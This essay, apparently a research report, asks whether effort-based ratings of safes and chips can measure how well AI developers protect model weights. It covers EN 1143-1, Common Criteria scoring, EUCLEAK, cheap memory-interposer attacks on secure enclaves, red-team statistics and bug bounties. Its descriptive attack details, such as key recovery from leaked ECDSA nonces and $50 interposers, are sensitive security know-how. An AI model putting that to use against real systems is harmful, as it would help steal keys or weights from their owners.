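The introduction to EN 1143-1 warns that real burglaries are likely to take considerably longer than the tests, depending on the criminal, the place and the tools available. It also warns that the results and their repeatability depend on the testing team's skill.

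The first warning also applies to UL's tests, because laboratories work in better conditions than burglars. ESSA adds that laboratory staff practise regularly and get several tries. The resulting error favours the owner, because a burglar would need more effort than the testers did.

The second warning is more serious, because a weak team will award a grade that the safe doesn't deserve. Mike Palmer Consultancy's *How safe is a safe?*, a set of slides from about 2011 by a British safe specialist, describes how ESSA and other industry bodies asked a laboratory, SSF Testing, to attack two safes, one already certified at grade III and the other at grade V. The laboratory found that the first deserved at most grade I and the second at most grade II.

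Going by the grade table, the first safe must have fallen at least a third short of a value on its certificate, and the second more than half short. SSF Testing had no chance to study the designs or plan its attacks, and it expected a full test to give even lower results.

The certificates came from an accredited body, but it was outside the European Fire and Security Group, which monitors the quality of test laboratories. The organisations that ordered the retest were hardly neutral, because Western European manufacturers were losing business to cheaper safes at the time. Two safes are also a very small sample, but insurers took the results seriously. Aviva told its surveyors to mark down safes tested by laboratories outside the group by two grades, or by one if the safe was grade 0 or I. The Association of Insurance Surveyors suggested a similar reduction and raised the option of giving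 such safes no rating.

So insurers no longer treated grades under the same standard as equal, even though the formula and tool lists were the same. Anyone who copies the method for AI companies would have to check the testers as well as the companies, and hacking probably leaves more room for differences in skill than drilling does.

### Explosives, gas and core drills

The ordinary test doesn't include explosives. A manufacturer who wants to claim resistance to them applies for an extra test and, if the safe passes, adds "EX" to the grade, as in "III EX".

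For the EX test on a safe of grade II, III or IV, the team places 70 grams of the explosive PETN in the middle of the empty interior, locks the door and sets off the charge. It then attacks the safe with tools. A grade II safe must still provide 4 RU of resistance and a grade V safe 14 RU, about a twentieth of what each needs for complete access in the ordinary test. An attack with category A tools reaches 4 RU in less than a minute, so the EX mark mainly means that the blast alone doesn't open the safe. The 2012 edition made the test harder by counting a hand-sized hole afterwards as a failure, whereas earlier rules counted only complete access.

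Cash machines are particularly vulnerable to gas attacks because they need openings for banknotes. The foreword to SIST's Slovenian edition of *Secure storage units* (2012) lists a gas test for cash-machine safes among that year's additions. The testers fill a flexible container inside the safe with acetylene and oxygen, ignite the mixture, and then attack the safe with tools, as in the EX test. The safe must have as many units remaining as the EX test requires.

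The third extra mark, CD, is for core drills, which cut out a cylinder of concrete or steel. A strongroom of grade VIII or higher can earn it by reaching 10,000 RU against such a drill. The standard allows several overlapping holes to count as one opening, like the holes the Hatton Garden gang drilled through the vault wall.

The CD requirement is far higher than the ordinary one. If a team uses one category S drill with a basic value of 245 and one diamond bit with a value of 70, a strongroom needs to resist the drill for only about 15 minutes to reach the 825 RU of an ordinary grade VIII. It would have to resist for more than four and a half hours to reach 10,000 RU. A jeweller worried about core drills should therefore look for the letters CD, because the grade number alone gives little assurance.

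### Updating the list of tools

Drills and grinders have improved a great deal since the standard first appeared in 1997, but its general description of burglary tools stayed the same until 2019, according to Chubbsafes' *T2 Certification*. That year, CEN's committees kept the original list of tools and added a newer one as an option, which a manufacturer can choose to earn the T2 mark.

According to Brookes in *T2 certification*, the new tool list has more powerful disc cutters with thinner discs, carbide-tipped hole cutters, circular saws, more thermal lances and stronger building hammers. Before the revision, independent laboratories tried new tools on a sample of safes. Some high-grade models would have lost up to two grades, so a grade V safe might give only grade III protection. ESSA also gives a drop of up to two grades for some higher-graded products.

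Chubbsafes reports that the committees left the old list unchanged because they had no evidence of significant weaknesses in certified safes during real burglaries. That may well be true, since burglars are slower than laboratory testers and most of them probably don't keep up with new hole cutters. The conclusion also suits the industry, which has thousands of certified safes in its catalogues and its customers' offices. Chubbsafes sells T2 safes, so it has a reason to stress the new tools.

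Two new safes can therefore both carry grade V even though one was tested only against the older list. Buyers can tell them apart by the T2 mark if they know to look for it. DIN's *Secure storage units*, a project notice from the German standards body, shows that another revision of EN 1143-1 began on 24 March 2026.

A 22-year gap between tool lists has apparently done limited harm to safes, but the same gap would make a rating for model weights worthless, because software flaws and the tools that exploit them change within months.

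### From grades to insured sums

Insurers turn the grade into money. The table gives the usual limits for cash in a safe in three countries. The Dutch figures come from Vereniging Geld- en Waardeberging's *Information flyer safes*, the Irish ones from the police advice on the Certified Safes Ireland site, and the British ones from Which? Trusted Traders' *Should you choose a digital or key-operated safe?*

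| Grade | Netherlands | Ireland | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | €7,000 | €7,500 | £6,000 |
| I | €10,000 | €12,500 | £10,000 |
| II | €25,000 | €25,000 | £17,500 |
| III | €45,000 | €50,000 | £35,000 |
| IV | €75,000 | €90,000 | £60,000 |
| V | €125,000 | €150,000 | £100,000 |
| VI | €250,000 | €200,000 | £150,000 |

From grade 0 to grade VI, the resistance units needed for complete access rise about 13-fold, from 30 to 400. The cash limits rise faster, by a factor of 25 in Britain, 27 in Ireland and 36 in the Netherlands. Insurers evidently think a safe with twice the resistance units can hold more than twice the money.

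They agree less about other valuables, which are harder for a thief to sell than cash is to spend. The Dutch limit for valuables is twice the cash limit, and the Irish limit is five times the cash limit. *The purchase and installation of safes*, guidance for churches from the British insurer Ecclesiastical, normally allows ten times the cash limit for items such as communion plate. The safe is the same in each case, so these multiples must reflect local judgement about thieves and their markets.

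The Dutch association bases its figures on an uninhabited, unguarded building in a town, with no security measures. No guards will come, so the insurer is presumably relying on the work of breaking into the safe to deter burglars or make them give up. An owner can therefore use an effort rating to compare the effort an attack takes with the value of what the attacker would get, as well as to compare delay with response time.

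An alarm still raises the amount a safe can hold. Wertheim's *Resistance Grades for Safes* lists recommendations for Germany and Austria, under which a grade III safe in a business can hold €100,000, or €200,000 if it is connected directly to a certified burglar alarm. In a private home, the same safe can hold €200,000 without an alarm and €400,000 with one.

The cover also depends on proper installation. A free-standing safe under 1,000 kilograms must have a hole for anchoring, and up to grade III the anchoring must withstand a pull of 50 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of five tonnes. Under the Irish advice, the certificate is invalid if the safe is not anchored correctly, because thieves could take it away and open it at leisure.

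For grade VII and above, the Dutch flyer gives no sum and refers owners to their insurer. Model weights would fall in that range, because the $78 million that RAND cited as the cost of training GPT-4 is hundreds of times the largest cash limit in the table. That figure doesn't include any harm a thief might do with the copy.

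## Has rating by attacker effort worked for computer products?

Common Criteria is an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products, such as the chips in bank cards. A developer submits a product and states what it protects and what kind of attacker it should resist. An accredited laboratory tries to break it, and a public certification body reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. The scheme dates from the 1990s, so there is a long record to judge it by.

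Common Criteria gives each attack a score, called its *attack potential*, by adding up points for five kinds of effort. EN 1143-1 adds up time and tools in much the same way, but Common Criteria gives separate points for the attackers' skill and inside knowledge.

### How an attack earns points

The evaluation manual from Common Criteria (2022) gives these points for products in general:

| Factor | Points |
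|---|---|
| Elapsed time | up to a day 0, a week 1, two weeks 2, a month 4, two months 7, three months 10, four months 13, five months 15, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | unlimited access 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
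| Equipment | standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several kinds of bespoke equipment 9 |

Elapsed time covers working out the attack and carrying it out. A proficient attacker knows how this type of product behaves, while an expert also understands the algorithms inside it and how to devise new attacks. Knowledge is "restricted" if the developer shares it under a non-disclosure agreement, "sensitive" if it stays within particular teams, and "critical" if only a few people have it.

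The window of opportunity measures how much access an attack needs. An attack that needs less than a day scores 1 point, and one that needs a month or more scores 10, because long access makes detection more likely. If an intruder needs two weeks beside a machine and regular patrols would catch him sooner, the evaluators can rule the attack out. According to the manual, this reasoning doesn't apply to a product that attackers can reach over a network.

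The total places the attack in a band. A product can claim one of five levels of resistance, VAN.1 to VAN.5, and the lowest-scoring attack that works determines the highest level the product can have.

| Points for the attack | Attack potential needed | Highest level the product can claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | basic | none |
| 10–13 | enhanced-basic | VAN.2 |
| 14–19 | moderate | VAN.3 |
| 20–24 | high | VAN.4 |
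| 25 or more | beyond high | VAN.5 |

The manual gives the example of a terminal that requires a secret number of at least four digits. No digit may repeat, and runs such as 7654 are not allowed, which leaves 5,026 four-digit numbers. The terminal locks for an hour after six wrong guesses, but it resets its count of wrong guesses after five minutes. An attacker can therefore make five guesses every five minutes without locking it, and would find a four-digit number in about 42 hours on average. Someone with no expertise and no knowledge of the product could do this within a week using standard equipment, so the attack scores 1 point and the terminal fails every level.

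As with the European tool coefficients, the points come from expert judgment. Common Criteria calls them "not mathematically proven" and lets evaluators adjust them for different technologies. The time scale also stops at six months, so an attack that takes seven months gets the same points for time as one that takes seven years.

### Finding an attack and repeating it

Smartcards have their own table of points. CESTI LETI, an evaluation laboratory, explained that attacks on cards develop extremely quickly and that powerful ones aren't always costly. The current European version of the table is *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), published by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. It divides every attack into two phases and scores each phase.

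*Identification* means finding the attack and showing that it succeeds. It ends with a script of step-by-step instructions. *Exploitation* means repeating the attack on another card. The evaluators assume that a different attacker does this using the script, so exploitation may need less time and skill.

A bank cares about this difference because it has millions of cards in circulation. If an attack takes a year to find but an amateur can repeat it in an hour, every card is in danger once someone publishes the script. The bank may lose only a few cards if each repetition takes an expert a month. In an extreme case, the first attack reveals a master key that all the cards share, and exploitation then scores no points because no work remains.

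Thiebeauld (2015) gives a complete score for an attack on a *secure element*, a small chip that stores cryptographic keys. The attacker measures a physical signal, such as power consumption, while the chip encrypts data, then uses statistics to find the key that best explains the measurements.

| Factor | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | less than a month: 3 | less than a day: 3 |
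| Expertise | expert: 5 | proficient: 2 |
| Knowledge of the product | critical: 6 | public: 0 |
| Samples | fewer than ten: 0 | fewer than ten: 0 |
| Equipment | specialised: 3 | specialised: 4 |
| Total | 17 | 9 |

The attack scores 17 + 9 = 26 points. ENISA's bands for smartcards start at 16 points for basic resistance, 21 for enhanced-basic, 25 for moderate and 31 for high. A chip that this attack breaks therefore resists moderate attackers at best, and can't get the highest certificate.

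Under the general table, the same attack would score about 4 for time, 6 for expertise, 11 for knowledge, 1 for opportunity and 4 for equipment. The total is also 26, but on that table 26 is "beyond high", so the chip would pass VAN.5. The two tables use the same terms, but smartcard makers face a much stricter test, so a "high" rating means little unless the buyer knows which table the laboratory used.

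Six of the 26 points depend on the developer keeping the chip's design secret. If someone leaked the relevant documents, the score would fall to 20 and the chip's resistance rating would drop two bands, from moderate to basic, although the chip hadn't changed.

The two phases matter differently for model weights. A stolen model is like the master key, because the thief only has to steal it once. A developer's protection therefore depends on the effort needed for the first successful theft. The effort needed to repeat an attack matters when the same tools work against several developers, or when a state already has them from earlier operations.

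### EUCLEAK

The best-known recent failure of a top rating involves chips from Infineon, a German manufacturer. Roche (2024) showed in *EUCLEAK* how to copy the secret key from a YubiKey 5, a device people plug into a computer to prove their identity when logging in. The flaw was in Infineon's cryptographic software, which many other products use.

The chip proves its identity by signing messages. For each signature it picks a new random number *k* and calculates

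*s* = *k*<sup>−1</sup>(*h* + *rd*) mod *N*

where *d* is the secret key, *h* is a number computed from the message, *r* and *s* make up the signature, and *N* is a public constant. Anyone who learns *k* for one signature can rearrange the formula to get the key:

*d* = *r*<sup>−1</sup>(*ks* − *h*) mod *N*

The chip has to calculate *k*<sup>−1</sup>, and the time Infineon's software took to do this depended on the number it was working on. Roche held an electromagnetic probe over the chip and measured these small timing differences from its emissions. Infineon had disguised *k* by multiplying it by another random number, but that number was apparently only 32 bits long, so a computer could try all the possibilities.

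The owner of a YubiKey can't see or choose its secret key, which makes the device hard to study. Roche therefore practised on a cheap smartcard with a similar Infineon chip, on which he could load his own keys. The project took two years, with long pauses, and at one point he decided to give it up for good.

The equipment cost about €10,000, including the computer. For the YubiKey, Roche also used a more expensive oscilloscope, which added about €30,000, though he was confident that the cheaper one would have been enough. An attacker has to open the device and take measurements for a few minutes. The calculations afterwards took Roche about a day, and he expected that more engineering could cut this to less than an hour.

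According to Roche, the flaw had gone undetected for 14 years and through about 80 evaluations, at VAN.5 for most of the chips and VAN.4 for a type used in computers. Infineon returned with new versions of the same products, so his lists show 77 certificates for only 19 chip models. Laboratories still had many chances to find the flaw, and unlike Roche, they had access to the source code.

A rough count from his account suggests how far the rating was off. The lowest plausible score on ENISA's scale is 18:

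- Finding the attack took one expert (5 points) more than a month (5) with standard equipment (1).
- A proficient attacker (2) could repeat it within a day (3) with standard equipment (2).

A generous count includes points for several kinds of expert, specialised equipment, a longer search and slower repetition, plus two more because nobody knew that the practice card could stand in for a YubiKey. The total is 30. Either way, the attack scores below the 31 points that mark high resistance.

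The laboratories probably missed the flaw because they had much less time and focused on known techniques. ENISA expects testing a new chip to take about three person-months, and says an evaluator is unlikely to spend more than three months attacking a product. Evaluators also work from a shared catalogue of attacks, though ENISA encourages them to look for new ones. Roche believed that nobody had shown this kind of attack on this algorithm before, and he cites a 2020 paper that described the algorithm as safe. A top certificate is therefore good evidence that a product resists known attacks, but weaker evidence that it would withstand a patient researcher with a new idea. A frontier developer's most capable adversaries would be that patient and have more money.

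Infineon had a working patch within about three months of Roche's report. heise online's *EUCLEAK* reports that the German certification authority issued three new certificates for updated chips while still examining other products. But owners can't update the software on a YubiKey, so the older devices remain vulnerable. Kondziela's *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (2025) reports that by late 2024 someone had asked the security company NCC Group to duplicate the attack.

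### Confidential computing and the fifty-dollar attack

A developer who runs a model in another company's data centre has to trust the people who operate the machines. *Confidential computing* is supposed to reduce the need for that trust. The processor encrypts the memory a customer's program uses so that the operating system and the cloud company can't read it. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, explains that the processor can also sign an *attestation*, a statement that it ran the code the customer wanted.

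In 2025, researchers broke these protections with a device called an *interposer*, which sits between the processor and a memory module and gives access to the data passing between them:

- In WireTap, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue recorded encrypted memory and built what Intel describes as a dictionary from encrypted values to the original data. This works when the data can take only a few values.
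- In Battering RAM, researchers from KU Leuven and Birmingham made the processor confuse one memory location with another, which let them read and change protected data. SecurityWeek puts the cost of their device at $50. The same team had earlier broken AMD's protections with $10 of equipment.
- In TEE.fail, the WireTap researchers extended their method to DDR5, a newer kind of server memory. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the equipment cost less than $1,000 and that they extracted keys from fully updated Intel and AMD machines.

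Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) puts the cost of the first two attacks at $50 to $1,000. ENISA's scale counts equipment costing up to €10,000 as standard, so even the most expensive interposer would add only 1 point for finding an attack and 2 for repeating it. By Schneier's account, TEE.fail also requires the attacker to take control of the operating system's kernel, its most privileged part, although the attack itself takes three minutes.

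TEE.fail also defeated Nvidia's confidential computing, using keys from the main processor rather than breaking into the GPU itself. AI workloads could then run with no protection while the attestation still looked valid. If a developer releases its weights to any machine with a valid attestation, an attacker could use this method to obtain them in readable form.

The vendors replied that they had never promised to stop such attacks. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no fix because physical attacks are out of scope, and Intel (2025) kept its earlier position that its protections do not cover such attacks.

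This answer is partly fair, because a processor designer can leave it to the data centre to keep intruders away from the memory slots, just as a safe's owner can rely on guards. Common Criteria also judges products in their intended environment. But the people most likely to get three minutes alone with a server are the data centre's staff, and SecurityWeek notes that vendors designed the technology to protect data even from malicious insiders. A customer could easily miss that this protection excludes an insider with a $50 device. A rating for weight security would need to state such exclusions beside the grade, as GSA does when it warns that a label covers the door and not the vault.

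### Whether certification raised the cost of attack

EUCLEAK reflects badly on Common Criteria, but it also shows how much work it can take to attack a certified chip. Roche needed specialist skills, two years of intermittent work and physical access to the device. An attacker has to repeat the measurements for every secret key, and may also need the victim's password. Nobody can carry out the attack remotely. Roche strongly advised people to keep using affected products rather than switch to ones without a secure element.

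An earlier case supports the same conclusion. In 2021 Roche's company, NinjaLab, copied a cryptographic key from Google's Titan security key, which contains a chip from another manufacturer, NXP. The attack took about ten hours with the device and six more hours of calculation.

The contrast with confidential computing is suggestive, but it is far from a controlled experiment. The equipment for Battering RAM cost $50 and defeated processors whose designers had chosen not to defend against physical attacks. The equipment for EUCLEAK cost about 200 times as much and defeated chips that laboratories had spent years attacking physically. These prices leave out the researchers' time, and a server processor is far more complicated than a secure element. Roche attributes much of the strength of secure elements to their simplicity, since they have as few functions as possible. Certification probably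 encourages that simplicity, because every change brings more testing, but a careful manufacturer might choose it anyway.

The scheme's tables also stay more current than those in safe standards. The European tool list for safes went 22 years without an update, while the EU has issued several versions of its smartcard document since October 2022. ENISA says the equipment categories need regular revision as tools become cheaper.

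### Why a chip is easier to rate than a company

The laboratory that tests a chip knows exactly what it is testing because the design is fixed, and the certificate has to be updated if the manufacturer changes the design. The chip has few interfaces for receiving commands. The laboratory can buy or request many identical samples and destroy them one after another. ENISA calculates how many samples an attacker could plausibly obtain. For a card with a production run of 20,000, it treats finding an attack as impractical if that would take more than about 1,000 samples.

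Lecture slides from TU Graz (2024) point out that evaluators work with a defined asset, configuration and user behaviour, while a real attacker may trick the users, change the configuration, or break into the offices where engineers develop the product. Common Criteria covers some of these attacks by inspecting the developer's sites, but the score applies only to the chip.

For model weights, the target includes almost everything an attacker might go after. An AI company changes its software and staff all the time, and its weights may sit on thousands of machines. No laboratory has an identical copy of the company that it could wreck and replace. A tester who damages the real systems could halt the business, and people who notice the first attack will behave differently during the second.

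The smartcard method fits even connected devices poorly. In *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform*, prepared for an industry body that sets standards for secure chips, O’Donoghue (2026) lists the problems. Laboratories apply the method to products it was never meant for. It concentrates on physical attacks, while remote ones matter more for a device on a network, and counting samples does little to help rate them. Manufacturers also patch connected devices regularly, so the product in use soon differs from the one the laboratory tested.

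O'Donoghue's example is an attack on the protected area of a Qualcomm phone chip, which required four separate flaws. Each took one expert with standard equipment up to a week or a month to find. ENISA's rules give the whole route one score, based on the highest level of expertise and equipment needed, so the extra flaws raise only the time score. One flaw that takes just under a month to find scores 3 points for time, and four in a row score only 5. In the physical security manuals, by contrast, the delays from a fence, a wall and a door add up.

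That is a serious problem for rating a company, because an attacker will usually have to get through several layers of defence to reach its weights. Adding up the layers' scores wouldn't solve it, since Common Criteria warns that one flaw may make another easier to exploit. A stolen administrator's password, for example, might let an attacker through every layer at once.

O'Donoghue also lists AI agents as a new topic under the time needed to find a flaw. If an agent can do a month of an expert's searching in a day, the attack scores fewer points for time and perhaps for expertise. The certificate would then overstate the product's resistance, even though the product had not changed.

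## Can a red team measure how hard an organisation is to break into?

A *red team* is a group that an organisation authorises to attack it in order to test its defences. Red teams usually attack the real organisation because there is no copy to test on. They send deceptive emails to staff, look for unpatched software, check for unlocked doors, and move from one system to the next towards an agreed target. They then report how they got in or, if they failed, what they tried.

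Suppose four people spend six weeks attacking an AI developer. They get in through a contractor's laptop and copy a file that stands in for the model weights. The developer has learned of one route, which took this team 24 person-weeks. There may be an easier route that the team never tried, such as a forgotten server with a default password. The 24 person-weeks are therefore an upper limit on the effort needed for the easiest attack.

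Even that limit applies only to attackers with the team's skills, tools and starting access, and only until the developer closes the route. The team may also have been lucky. If most teams of the same quality would have needed six months to find the laptop, 24 person-weeks underestimates the average effort, although anyone who reads the report can now repeat the attack with less effort than the team needed.

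If a four-person red team fails to break in after six weeks, the developer learns only that those four people didn't find a way in during that time. Someone else might find one, such as a forgotten server, in an afternoon. A failed exercise therefore doesn't establish the minimum effort needed to break in.

Vault tests have the same flaw, since a cleverer team might have opened a TL-30 safe in under 30 minutes. The flaw matters less for vaults because a steel door has far fewer ways through it than a company has ways in, and a better method saves less time against hard metal. Vault testers can still miss the best attack, as the retest of two European safes showed.

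### Three clean tests, or fifty-nine

Repeating the test should help. Let *p* be the chance that a red team of a certain quality succeeds in one exercise. If *n* exercises are independent and comparable, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper limit on *p* is the value that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>

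With any higher value of *p*, a run of *n* failures would happen less than one time in twenty.

| Clean tests in a row | 95% upper limit on the chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
| 299 | just under 1% |

If a red team has failed to break into a company in three out of three exercises, the results are still compatible with a team that succeeds more often than not. For larger numbers of tests, all of them failed break-ins, the upper 95% confidence limit on the team's success rate is about three divided by *n*, the number of tests.

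The company's assessors also know other things about its defences, but that knowledge has to be quite strong to change the picture. If they begin by treating every value of *p* from 0 to 100% as equally likely, three clean tests bring their best estimate down to 20%, and they still can't rule out 50% at the same level of confidence.

A limit of 5% per attempt may not be good enough either, because real attackers can try again and only one attempt has to succeed for the weights to be stolen. If ten groups each have a 5% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or 40%.

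Some engineers have written requirements that resemble a vault rating. In a keynote talk on validating secure systems, Sanders gave the example of a messaging system that should keep all its critical functions under sustained attack by a "Class-A" red team with three months of planning, and should stop 95% of attacks from achieving their objectives for 12 hours. This requirement is precise about time and preparation, but to demonstrate the 95% figure with 95% confidence, the testers would need to run 59 independent 12-hour attacks with no successes, or 93 if one succeeded.

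### Why the tests don't add up

The calculation assumes that, for a given *p*, one test's result doesn't affect or predict another's. Red-team exercises rarely meet that condition. A team that doesn't know a technique won't use it in any exercise, so its tenth exercise may add almost nothing to its first. Teams from different companies may have taken the same courses and bought the same tools, so they may miss the same techniques.

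The result of a security test can depend heavily on which attacker is used. For *An Empirical Study of Automated Adversary Emulators*, Holm and Helgeson ran 1,700 hours of automated attacks in a *cyber range*, a practice network built for attacks. A program called Lore found every machine and compromised 97% of them on average. Another, Caldera, compromised 7%, and a third, Infection Monkey, compromised none. An owner who tested the network only with Infection Monkey could have run 59 tests with no machine compromised and still not learned how vulnerable the network was to Lore.

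The tests also have to be comparable: each must face the same defences and have the same chance of success. But a sensible company fixes whatever a red team finds, so the next team faces different defences. If each exercise lasted 12 weeks and they ran one after another, 59 exercises would take more than 13 years, and by then the company would have replaced most of its original network.

The attackers' effort varies just as much. Sandia National Laboratories' *Keep telling yourself* describes red-team attacks that might last from a week to five months. Another Sandia page, *Red Team Methodology*, warns that a team with the skills to imitate an adversary may not use them all in every assessment, and that the client can't tell without records of what the team did. Schab (2017), in *Tackling DoD Cyber Red Team Deficiencies Through Systems Engineering*, found that American military red teams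 often lack the time and staff to copy the real threat. If a red team fails to break in, it may therefore be because the defences were strong or because the budget ran out.

Repeated tests are easier when each attack is small and harmless. At the University of Twente in the Netherlands, Trajce Dimkov lent laptops to 30 randomly chosen members of staff, telling them it was for a user survey, and asked students to steal them. *Stealing for science* (2012) reports that the students stole all thirty with little difficulty. If the thefts were independent, the chance that students could steal a given laptop was above 90%, with 95% confidence. Because the staff were chosen at random, it is reasonable to apply the result to other staff. An AI developer could test its employees' response to fake emails in the same way, but it doesn't have many copies of the whole route to its weights from which to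 pick thirty at random.

Recording what a red team's test covered, as well as its result, helps to measure how hard an organisation is to break into. *Statistical Review of the Cyber Test Process* recommends measuring *coverage*, how much of the range of possible conditions a test explored, and *power*, its chance of detecting a problem that is there. These figures let engineers tell when they have tested enough and show customers how much assurance they have bought. But measuring coverage requires a list of possible attacks, and a new kind of attack won't be on it.

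### Thirteen students and a Unix network

A more ambitious idea is to measure the effort each break-in takes, as engineers measure how long a machine runs before it fails. In 1993 researchers from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden and City University in London tried this on a working computer system, in what they believed was the first experiment of its kind.

Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues (1993), in *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting*, explained that elapsed time alone can't measure a system's security, because a system may go a year without being attacked. They wanted to measure attackers' effort, which combines their education, skill and experience with their time, money and other resources. A system's security would then be the probability that it withstands a given amount of effort without a breach.

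The target was a network of 22 Sun workstations and a file server, which other people kept using as normal. The attackers were final-year computer engineering students with ordinary accounts and physical access to the workstations. They could not work together, and they had to report their hours, methods and successes. Thirteen of the 22 people who came to the briefing took part, over seven weeks.

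The students got in easily. All nine who tried to take full control of a workstation by restarting it in a maintenance mode succeeded, and seven of them went on to take over the server. Six students ran password-guessing programs, and one of these runs used all 22 workstations for about a day and revealed seven passwords. A student who recorded other users' keystrokes collected 28 passwords, including the system administrator's. About two thirds of the methods were standard ones that the students appeared to know already.

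The pilot worked less well as a measurement. Some students filed one report for a sequence of attacks that others counted as two, and some activity went unreported. The researchers concluded that the totals, 37 attack reports and 25 breach reports, meant little in themselves. They also had no way to convert skill into hours. Partly to avoid that problem, they had chosen students of similar expertise, so the results couldn't show how a professional would have done.

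*A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior* (Jonsson and Olovsson, 1997) uses data from intrusion experiments to propose that attackers go through three phases. In the *learning phase*, they know too little to succeed often. In the *standard attack phase*, they work through known methods, and breaches come much faster. Once those methods run out, they enter the *innovative attack phase*, where they have to invent new methods and their chance of success falls again.

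In the standard phase, the times between breaches followed an exponential distribution. If the mean time to a breach is *m* hours, the chance that a system survives *t* hours of attack is

*P*(*T* > *t*) = *e*<sup>−*t*/*m*</sup>

where *T* is the time of the next breach. This is the simplest model in reliability engineering, so the result raised the hope that engineers could forecast break-ins as they forecast the failure of components.

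Under the exponential model, hours of hacking don't add up to progress as minutes of drilling do. A burglar who has drilled for ten minutes has less steel left to get through, but an attacker who has failed for ten hours is no closer than at the start, and one who has just begun may succeed at once. If a system survives 100 hours of attack, the same reasoning as for clean tests gives a 95% lower limit on *m*, the mean time to break in, of 100 / ln 20, or about 33 hours. With a mean of 33 hours, an attacker has a 5% chance of getting in during the first 1.7 hours, which a label reading "withstood 100 hours" would not convey.

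The model describes one group of attackers using known methods. A patient state or a researcher like Roche, who broke the Infineon chip, would do their important work in the innovative phase, where breaches are rare and the experiments provide little data to extrapolate from.

### Adversary work factor

American military researchers tried something similar with more capable attackers. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, had run more than a dozen laboratory experiments with live red teams since April 1999, according to *Lessons learned in using live red teams in IA experiments* (2003). According to *NSPW 2000*, dblp's listing of the proceedings, Gregg Schudel and Bradley Wood presented a way to measure the results at a workshop in Ireland in September 2000. Their measure, *adversary work factor*, was the effort an attacker has to spend to reach a goal.

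Bellevue University's *Is it time of Security Rating of Software and Systems?* quotes other researchers' hypothesis that work factor is "a quantifiable metric" that can reveal the relative strengths and weaknesses of complex systems. Those researchers developed a method for observing and reporting work factor. The paper goes further and calls for construction and performance standards for all computer systems, modelled on UL's ratings for safes.

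The word "relative" in the hypothesis is important because a comparison of attack times can be informative even if the absolute times are not. If a red team needs 20 hours to defeat a network and 60 after its owner adds a new defence, the defence probably helped. But the same team will have learned about the network during the first attack, which shortens the second, while a new team may be more or less skilled. A laboratory can reduce this problem by using several teams and changing the order of the attacks, but a company that hires one red team a year can't.

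An absolute rating also needs a way to combine hours, skill and money into one number. EN 1143-1 and Common Criteria do this with tables that committees agreed on. *GAUGE* (2026), a framework for measuring the strength of cryptography, treats a security estimate as a function of the cost model instead of giving a single total, so the estimate depends on the kind of attacker. Rating an organisation this way would produce a table of estimates for different attackers, and each estimate would need its own evidence.

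Other researchers have tried to calculate the effort without staging attacks. In a method by Leversage and Byres, analysts map the routes through a network, estimate how long each step takes for attackers of different skill, and derive a mean time to compromise. *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) credits the method with recognising that a slower attack deters attackers and gives defenders more chance to detect them, which is also why delay matters in a vault. But the paper notes that nobody has validated ways to estimate some of the critical inputs. It also cites Verendel, who concluded that "quantified security is a weak hypothesis" after surveying earlier attempts to measure security.

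### What would a thief have to pay?

Economists have long used price to combine different kinds of effort into one measure. Schechter (2002), in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, proposed rating software by its *cost to break*, the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a flaw in it. A buyer could then compare that cost with the value of what the software protects. Schechter suggests that a system nobody can break for less than $1,000 is strong enough to protect $100 from an attacker who wants money.

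A market would establish a product's cost to break. If a company offers a reward for a working attack on a rival's product and somebody claims it, the cost to break is at most the reward, because a criminal could have bought the same attack for that price. To set a lower limit on the cost to break its own product, a company offers a reward for every new flaw and repairs each one until the reports stop. Anyone who could find another flaw for less than the reward would presumably have reported it. RSA, an American security company, had already offered up to $200,000 for breaking the keys in its encryption system.

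Starting with a large reward would be expensive, since the company might have to pay it for dozens of easy flaws. Schechter therefore suggested starting low and raising the reward over time. Suppose it starts at $5,000 and rises by $5,000 a month. Anna can find a flaw for $12,000 worth of work and Ben can find the same one for $22,000. Anna would like to wait for a bigger reward, but if she waits until it reaches $25,000, Ben may claim it first. This competition keeps the reward close to the cost of finding the flaw.

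A public bounty is the only method here that gives a lower limit on the cost of finding a flaw, because it invites everyone to attack rather than a single team. That limit depends on capable people taking part. If nobody claims a $100,000 reward, it might be because no flaw can be found for less, or because the people who could find one haven't looked, don't trust the company to pay, or have a better offer. A government that wants to use a flaw for espionage won't report it for a reward.

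Schechter himself notes that the $1,000 comparison fails if the attacker can spread the cost over ten or more thefts. A flaw in software that every AI developer uses could be worth far more than the reward any one developer offers. Once an attacker owns the tools, the *marginal cost* of another attack may be close to zero.

The proposal was for packaged software, which strangers can buy and attack at home without harming anyone. An organisation would have to let strangers attack its live systems and distinguish them from real thieves. The cheapest way in might also be to bribe an employee to copy the weights. A full market price would include that bribe, but a developer can hardly advertise a rising reward for its own staff to betray it. Rewards can still be useful for particular programs that protect the weights, especially if the developer can give researchers a separate copy of the program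 to attack.

### Why banks don't get a pass mark

Financial regulators have used red teams on whole institutions for more than a decade. The Bank of England launched its scheme, CBEST, in 2014, and the European Central Bank published a common framework for the EU, TIBER-EU, in 2018. Both use *threat-led* tests, in which the testers imitate groups that might target the institution.

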